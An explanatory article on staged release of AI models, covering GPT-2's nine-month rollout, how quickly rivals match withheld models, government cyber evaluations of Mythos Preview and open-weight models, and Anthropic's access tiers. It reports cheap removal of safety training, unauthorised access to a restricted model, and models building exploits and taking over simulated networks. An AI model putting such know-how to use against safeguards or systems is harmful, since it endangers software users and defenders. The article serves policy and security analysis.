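# Staged release of increasingly powerful AI models when several developers are close behind one another

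## What is staged release, and why was it tried?

Staged release means making a new AI model available in steps, to more users or with more of its abilities each time, with an assessment between steps. Developers use it when a model looks both useful and risky, and when internal tests cannot show how people will use it. Withholding the model permanently would forfeit its benefits and most of the evidence about its effects, while releasing it all at once would leave nobody time to react. But a developer usually expects to have a stronger model of its own soon, and expects other developers to reach the same capability at about the same time, so each stage has to serve its purpose before a rival's release makes waiting pointless.

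A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training. The number of weights, also called parameters, is a common measure of a model's size. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot undo the release. General release means that any paying customer, or the public, can use the model. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model in its own work, and it often begins before any outside release.

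### From closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options between total secrecy and total openness into six levels, using models released from 2018 to 2022 as examples.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More as time passes | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
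| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own page or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Build software on the model, under the developer's rules | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter a copy, though parts such as the training data may be missing | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Have every component, training data included | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

As the release levels in the table become more open, outsiders can more easily audit a model and do research on it, and power spreads beyond a few rich companies, but misuse becomes harder to control. Unlike the other entries, which are fixed levels, staged release is a move from one level to another. GPT-2 was released this way and ended up downloadable. Solaiman found no standard length for the stages, and observed that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes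 years.

The most important step in a staged release is the move from offering a model through an interface to letting people download it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a theory of release around this step. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model without giving them enough information to rebuild it. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the model, for what purposes, and with which of its abilities. It also requires modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining or copying the model. Each set is weak without the other. For example, even a carefully built refusal to help with some task does little if the user can train it away.

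Shevlane argues for the interface on the grounds that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who shares only some of the information hopes to give users enough to do good but too little to do harm, and software cannot be divided that way. Microsoft researchers worried about the offensive output of DialoGPT, a chatbot, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless until users found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Information also spreads, and nobody can recall it. An interface avoids both problems because the developer can watch how people use the model, block those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) restates the argument for current models. As evidence that safeguards on downloaded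 models are easy to remove, it cites an earlier team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

One objection is that this leaves the developer in charge of who gets what access. Shevlane partly accepted the objection and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. But he doubted that publishing weights spreads power in the usual sense, because it lets users do what they like with the model without giving them a say over what others do with it.

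### Staging by size, by user and by ability

A developer who makes several versions of a model can release the small ones first, either as downloads or through an interface. This approach assumes that a smaller model is less dangerous and that its reception provides some information about the larger one. The assumption is roughly right but crude. The small versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including useful tasks, and there was no control over how people modified them. Shevlane therefore classed GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

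In staging by user group, a developer gives the full model to a few people first and to more people later. This produces evidence about the full model and lets researchers or defenders start work early. The best-known later case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which went to chosen users first in 2026. The weakness of this approach is that the model can leak. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

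The remaining method is to open the model to many people with some abilities switched off. For example, Google's Vision API could recognise faces only from a set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use even that. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it generally considered safe, those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case. Developers can't enforce such limits once people have downloaded the model, so staging by ability suits models offered through an interface. A developer can also combine it with staging by user, giving an ability to people it has checked and blocking it for everyone else.

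### The GPT-2 announcement

OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could often continue coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that such models could be used to generate misleading news articles, impersonate people, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to allow more time for discussion.

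This was unusual in the field. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and describes a science in which people routinely upload their models so that colleagues can check the results. Models have a kind of "diplomatic immunity", in that they are treated as objects of knowledge and not as machines that might hurt someone. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before.

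Many researchers objected to the move. VentureBeat reported that month that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those calling it a publicity stunt and fear-mongering. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that a few journalists had been able to try the full model before the research came out, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the move felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed researchers down without any real long-term gain in safety. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that it hurt students and academics with few resources and would hardly hinder a malicious group, which could work from the published paper.

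OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage answered that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad, and that OpenAI was considering giving vetted researchers access. Dario Amodei, then also at OpenAI, cited social media as a warning, saying that the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be changing democratic debate. When critics complained that anyone could copy GPT-2 cheaply, OpenAI replied that this was exactly why it had raised the alarm.

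Outsiders cannot settle the question of motive. The publicity did have a downside, though. When OpenAI's staff later monitored online forums for signs of misuse, they attributed the discussion they saw there to the media attention that had followed the announcement. The work of the next nine months counts against the charge that the announcement was a mere stunt, since much of it was tedious and some of it was unflattering to the model or the plan.

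### Nine months of stages

In May 2019 OpenAI named the approach and released the second size. The full sequence was 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (the first announcements gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models). OpenAI published sample outputs from all four sizes with the May model, so that others could study detection and bias without having the larger models. It also listed the factors it had weighed: how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, how soon others might replicate and publish, what misuse had appeared or could be inferred, how much demand there was for good uses, and what outside experts thought. The list included no thresholds, so readers could not tell from it which finding would stop the next release.

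The fullest account of what happened between stages is Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. (Irene Solaiman, who led that report at OpenAI, later drew up the gradient described above.) Four outside institutions studied the larger models under agreement:

- Cornell University tested how far readers believe machine-written news.
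- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at uses by extremists.
- The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can detect the model's text after someone has retrained it on a special subject.

Under the model agreement that OpenAI published with the report, partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. Only the partner's liability was unlimited. Negotiating such terms one institution at a time was slow, and every added partner raised the chance of a leak. Auditors may also fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*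 (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

To look for misuse, OpenAI divided potential offenders into low-skilled individuals, people with moderate programming skill who might build a tool for spam, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans from people who showed little technical understanding, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could detect only the first two groups, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

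The partners' findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury team retrained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and got substantively consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would likely need between 99.9% and 99.99%. On a platform where one post in a hundred is synthetic, a detector that errs 5% of the time in either direction flags about five genuine posts for every synthetic one it catches.

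### The replications

Meanwhile, other people were building the same thing. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had estimated what it would take in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and the new one was about ten times larger, so he estimated that renting eighty processors for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months. He was torn about the decision. A delay gives people time to prepare, much as a researcher who finds a security flaw warns those affected before publishing the details. But the attacker he feared most, a foreign power meddling in an election, could easily find $100,000, while many of the people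 who would have to defend against it could not.

The first attempt to replicate GPT-2 that drew wide notice came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money, and used a great deal of free computing from a Google programme for researchers (Leahy 2019, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*). In June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking with other researchers, including some at OpenAI, he decided not to publish it. The model was also a poor copy. Leahy's *Addendum* reports its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as 43.79 on one standard test, against 18.67 for GPT-2, and 109.47 on another, against 8.63. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but the GPT-2 paper had left out some training details and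 he had guessed others wrongly.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better, despite having no previous experience in language modelling. In August 2019 they and their colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2*. The model's perplexities were similar to the original's on most datasets. Google's research programme again supplied the computing, which they valued at about $50,000 at cloud prices, the same as Howard's figure. They adapted the code for GROVER, a similar model whose makers had also held back the larger versions at first. Gokaslan and Cohen said they published their model because many others could do the same, and because large language models were the best available means of detecting text from such models.

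So the head start was about six months, while OpenAI's schedule ran for nine. From August to November, OpenAI withheld a model even though anyone could download a near-equivalent. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Several developers followed OpenAI's example and held back larger models, and Leahy's change of mind shows that persuasion could work on an individual. But neither example nor persuasion was enough, because a model stays out of public hands only as long as every group able to build it agrees to withhold it. The replications limit what withholding can achieve, but they don't make it worthless. Leahy's trouble suggests that missing details do slow imitators down, and OpenAI expected its delay to work mainly on people of low and middling skill, who would have had to wait for someone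 else's copy.

### The final release

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019. The Next Web's headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), is fairly typical of how the press remembered the February announcement. OpenAI published the model partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and partly because of Cornell's survey. OpenAI reported that readers rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest, so the last step added little. Publishing would also help people working on detection. By then others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

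This reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what models already available make possible, and it is hard to fault on those terms. But it means the worrying results on propaganda and detection did not change the outcome, because they were arguments against such models existing at all, which OpenAI no longer controlled. The lack of visible misuse is harder to interpret. Perhaps the delay helped, perhaps the model was never very dangerous, or perhaps the people to worry about stayed off public forums. Jack Clark, who had worked on the decision, returned to it in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He drew a comparison with financial trading, where one can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it. That same year, Willison (2024) reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the smallest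 GPT-2 could be trained for about the price of a meal.

The plan's weakness, even before the announcement, was that OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would build and publish something similar, or how quickly. During the nine months, it mostly failed to find out how far replication efforts had got, since researchers tend to keep unpublished work to themselves. Solaiman and colleagues ended by asking AI laboratories to talk to one another before they publish, because the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what the others decide.

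## How soon do other developers match a model that is held back?

In 2019 OpenAI had to guess how far behind the other developers were. Several organisations now measure this lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and another reaching it. Their estimates run from a few weeks to about a year, depending on who is following and what counts as catching up. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was good at breaking into computer systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected other developers to follow before long. "More powerful models are going to come from us and from others," he said, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

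### How far apart developers are

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) sets out the arithmetic that most estimates use. If a model came out on date D and scores S on some test, and T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored S or more, the lag is D − T. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It scored 51 on an index of about ten tests, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag therefore measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. A developer with a record-breaking model wants to know how long the follower will take to match it, which nobody can measure until it has happened.

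The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, slightly more than its October 2025 estimate of three months and 7 points. But by Epoch AI's count the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. The four-month figure is lower partly because closed models improve in jumps. The usual method measures the lag from the first closed model that beat the open-weight model's score, even if it won by several points and the open-weight model still hasn't caught up with it. Seven months is probably the better estimate of how long open-weight models will take to match a new record.

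Leading American companies are closer together. On Epoch AI's index, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 23 days later, scored 153.7, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 in February 2026, 11 weeks after Gemini. The margins of error span several points, so the exact order means little. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Amodei described US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was arguing that a six-week delay in training is a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to stress how close the race is, but he also knows what his own company, Anthropic, has not released.

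The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that the model matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, a lag of four months. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, so measuring how far China lags behind the US is largely the same as measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

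*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) attributes a longer estimate, six months to a year, to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Zhang traces this figure to Epoch AI as well. The source appears to be a study, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, of when models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor match the frontier. That is a stricter condition than being available for download, which may explain the longer lag.

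### What a single lag hides

One number for the lag obscures which abilities are behind, as Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, points out. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models, in per cent, differ greatly from test to test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
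| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Security puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on a known flaw (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

In mathematics and science, GLM-5.2 is almost level, partly because every strong model scores near the top. It is far behind at building exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw. Developers can also train for well-known tests, and sometimes the answers leak into the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own.

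Long tasks widen the gap further. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the attack in 52% of attempts, while a model that is right 95% of the time completes it in 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, but the example shows how a small difference on short questions can become a large one in a real attack.

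The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measures open models' lag in cyber skills separately, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models of four months earlier. On the network, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It estimates from these results that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

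This trend is the opposite of the one in Epoch AI's general index, and a later estimate makes it less clear. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber skills alone. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did little to draw out their best performance.

The same lag matters more when progress is fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in the November 2025 estimate. At the faster pace, a model four months behind the leading model can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 35% as long.

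### Matching Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 40 organisations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. The forecast was already doubtful that day, because Axios also reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model.

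AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, but not how it would do against good defences.

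OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulation in two of ten attempts and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of security puzzles (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). AISI later reported three successes in ten for GPT-5.5, the same as the original Mythos result. With ten attempts each, a difference of one success is no evidence of a real gap.

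GPT-5.5 did not fully match Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests it did somewhat better on security puzzles but clearly worse at building exploits. Anthropic's model was also improving. AISI received a later version that finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Still, on the test that had set Mythos Preview apart, a rival matched the announced result in about two weeks, when the forecast had been at least six months.

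The 16 days are the time between two announcements. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally before April, and OpenAI had GPT-5.5 before releasing it, so the dates don't show when either company first had the ability. The releases also differed, because OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 widely with strict safeguards and gave less restricted versions only to defenders it had checked. AISI and CAISI can measure what a model can do with the safeguards off, but the public may be able to use much less of that ability.

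Open-weight models took longer. GLM-5.2, the strongest of them in June 2026, reached only step 11 of the simulation on average. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in suggesting that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the argument over access to Mythos no longer mattered. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the simulation in one of ten attempts, and that four publicly released closed models had already finished it.

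So 100 days after Anthropic announced a model that could finish the attack, an open-weight developer had one too. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The strongest American models achieved it in about 20. Whether Kimi K3 "matched" Mythos Preview depends on whether one success in ten counts and which ability a defender is worried about.

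Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both at building exploits. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged the best models by six to seven months across its whole set of cyber tests, which implies that it was about level with the best models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

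### Can cheaper models do the same work?

Security companies have also tested whether cheaper models can do the kind of work that made Mythos Preview alarming. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes two of these tests. Semgrep, which makes software for checking code, tested how well systems find one type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing a reference in a request. The score combines how many real flaws a system finds with how many of its alarms are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool, which scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system, which guides a model through steps built for the task, scored between 53% and 61%. Graphistry found that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security puzzles, while Claude Opus, running inside Graphistry's own software, solved 35.

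Much of the difference in these tests came from the software around the model, so a weaker model with good software can beat a stronger model without it. This favours followers, who can improve the software without training a model. But neither test repeated what Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done. It had searched whole operating systems for flaws nobody knew about, and found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Detecting one familiar type of flaw, or solving a puzzle known to have a solution, is a narrower task.

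But a cheaper model can do harm without matching Mythos Preview. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, they publish the repaired code before the update reaches users. The fix shows where the flaw is, so a model can skip the difficult search. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Running costs are falling too. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

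### Two companies and the same kind of discovery

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public and agreed with it on what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected because they use different mathematics.

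The encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are the clearest case so far of two leading developers reaching a dangerous ability at about the same time, and neither had released the model it used. Lags based on release dates miss such cases. The exact lag is unknown because the companies are withholding their discovery dates along with their methods, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes. The companies' statement also doesn't make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, the case shows that they had similar abilities, but not that either could have predicted what the other would find.

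Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that one of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anyone who read that report knew that such discoveries were possible and roughly where to look. The December announcement reveals less, but every other developer can still learn from it that there is something to find in cryptography now in use. The companies seem to expect others to look. In their statement, they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and urge everyone to move to the new standards.

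### Why capabilities spread

The most dependable reason other developers catch up is that training gets cheaper. Chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing for the same result, so training the smallest GPT-2 came to cost about as much as a meal. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, which spreads dangerous abilities that already exist. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the computing it already has, which helps the richest developers move on to new dangerous abilities.

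As a hypothetical example of how this produces a lag, suppose the leader spends four times as much on computing as a follower, and the computing needed for a given result halves every six months. If the follower's budget stays the same, it reaches the leader's present level in a year. If its budget also doubles every six months, it gets there in six months. The leader has also improved by then, so the follower can keep matching past models without ever taking the lead.

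Published methods shorten the lag because a follower can skip the leader's failed experiments. The borrowing goes both ways, as Chinese laboratories have pioneered several techniques now central to American models, according to *America First*, a commentary on the competition between the two countries. A follower may also catch up without a new base model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base, and attributed all of the gains to further training, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

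Know-how also spreads when people move between developers. Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, came from OpenAI. People who change employers can't legally take the code, but they remember which approaches worked. This effect is hard to measure, since the most useful thing a new colleague brings may be a warning not to spend three months on something that won't work.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This works only for abilities that the stronger model displays to its users. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot AI had learned from American models whose public versions refuse such work. If so, withholding a dangerous ability delays developers who depend on copying, but not a rival that develops the ability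 independently. Followers that rely on distillation might also slow down if the leaders did. *America First* makes this argument about Chinese developers, but acknowledges that nobody has found a good way to separate the contribution of distillation from that of the developers' own talent.

In the worst case, someone steals the weights and gets the whole model at once without paying to train it. Amodei gave better protection of the weights as a main reason for Anthropic's delay in training its next model. A thief still needs chips to run the model at scale, as does a developer that trains its own equivalent. Anthropic, which favours strict limits on chip exports to China, argues that the US has a substantial lead in computing but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. If that is right, a Chinese developer may match a capability within months but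 have trouble offering it to as many users.

### Working out the head start

For a developer planning a staged release, the lag matters because it limits the head start, the time defenders have with a capability before it is widely available:

**head start = rival's lag + rival's own delay before release − time before defenders get access**

The clock starts when the leading developer has the capability. The lag runs until the rival has it too. The rival may then spend time on tests or safeguards, which extends the head start, whereas every week the leader spends before giving defenders the model shortens it. The following numbers are illustrative:

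| | Closed rival | Open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's lag | 1 month | 5 months |
| Plus rival's own delay before release | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| Minus time before defenders get access | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| **Head start** | **1.5 months** | **5 months** |

Half a month is a realistic release delay for an open-weight rival. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Defenders may keep part of their advantage after the 1.5-month head start over a closed rival, because that rival can release its model with safeguards that block most attacks and can tighten them later. An open-weight rival has no such control, so the advantage is gone when the five-month head start ends.

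The leader directly controls only the last term. If it takes three months to give defenders access, the head start against the closed rival in the table becomes minus one month, and attackers may get the capability first. The leader also has to plan for the fastest rival rather than the average one. If three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of releasing a match within two months, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

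Most published lags are measured from one release to another, so they already include the rival's own delay. Adding that delay again in this formula would overstate the head start. The first defenders had access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, so their head start can be counted from that day. On the network simulation, it was 16 days against a closed rival. Against an open-weight rival, it was 111 days, assuming that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights on the date it had set and that one success in ten attempts counts as a match. The head start was longer for building complete exploits, because Kimi K3 could not yet do that at all.

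## Who gets a powerful model first, and when is access widened?

A head start helps only the defenders who have the model, so a developer that delays general release must decide who gets access first and when to widen it. Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented case. Within eight months of announcing Mythos Preview, the company had given about 200 organisations access to it and released a public version with misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests or answers. It had also set up a vetting scheme for specialists, and then paused the general release of newer models.

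| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: 11 launch partners and over 40 further organisations | Defensive work on their own and open-source software |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Meeting Anthropic's security requirements first |
| 9 June | Fable 5: any customer | Classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model |
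| 9 June | Mythos 5: existing users of Mythos Preview | Fewer safeguards; rollout in collaboration with the US government |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a code-scanning product: Enterprise customers | Customers get findings and suggested patches, but no direct use of the model |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1: approved applicants, in three tiers | Identity checks, account security and, for the higher tiers, proof of expertise |
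| 9 November | Fable 5.2: any customer; Mythos 5.2: vetted security and life-science users | Classifiers for Fable, vetting for Mythos |
| 30 November | Nobody: Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |

### The finding behind the restriction

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, and its ability to attack software came from its programming ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model took a few weeks to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. Axios reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the last public model before it, had found about 500 in open-source software. Mythos Preview could also write exploits, and in testing it reproduced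 a flaw and built a demonstration attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases.

Anthropic's announcement gave no score above which the company would withhold a model. Before April, it had tested Mythos Preview internally and with a very small outside group. Logan Graham told Axios that the feedback was "overwhelmingly clear", that Anthropic then chose the restricted launch, and that it had never formally planned to make this version generally available. So the restriction was a judgement based on a large jump in ability and early testers' reactions. This is reasonable when good tests for an ability barely exist. But, as with OpenAI's list of factors in 2019, outsiders couldn't tell which result would have led to a different decision.

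Anthropic made the wide release of Mythos-class models conditional on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It did not specify how well those safeguards had to work.

### The first 200 organisations

Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. The outside launch partners were nine technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The other organisations in the programme build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

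The argument for starting with so few organisations is that a few dozen well-chosen ones can protect a great many people, while each extra user of the model adds some risk of a leak. When Microsoft uses the model to repair a flaw in Windows, for example, everyone who installs the update benefits without needing access to the model.

A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without authorisation on the day of the announcement and kept using it regularly, according to a source and documents cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Giving fifty organisations access can mean thousands of employees, contractors and accounts, any of which could let in an unauthorised user.

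In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion brought in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code governments and other organisations depend on.

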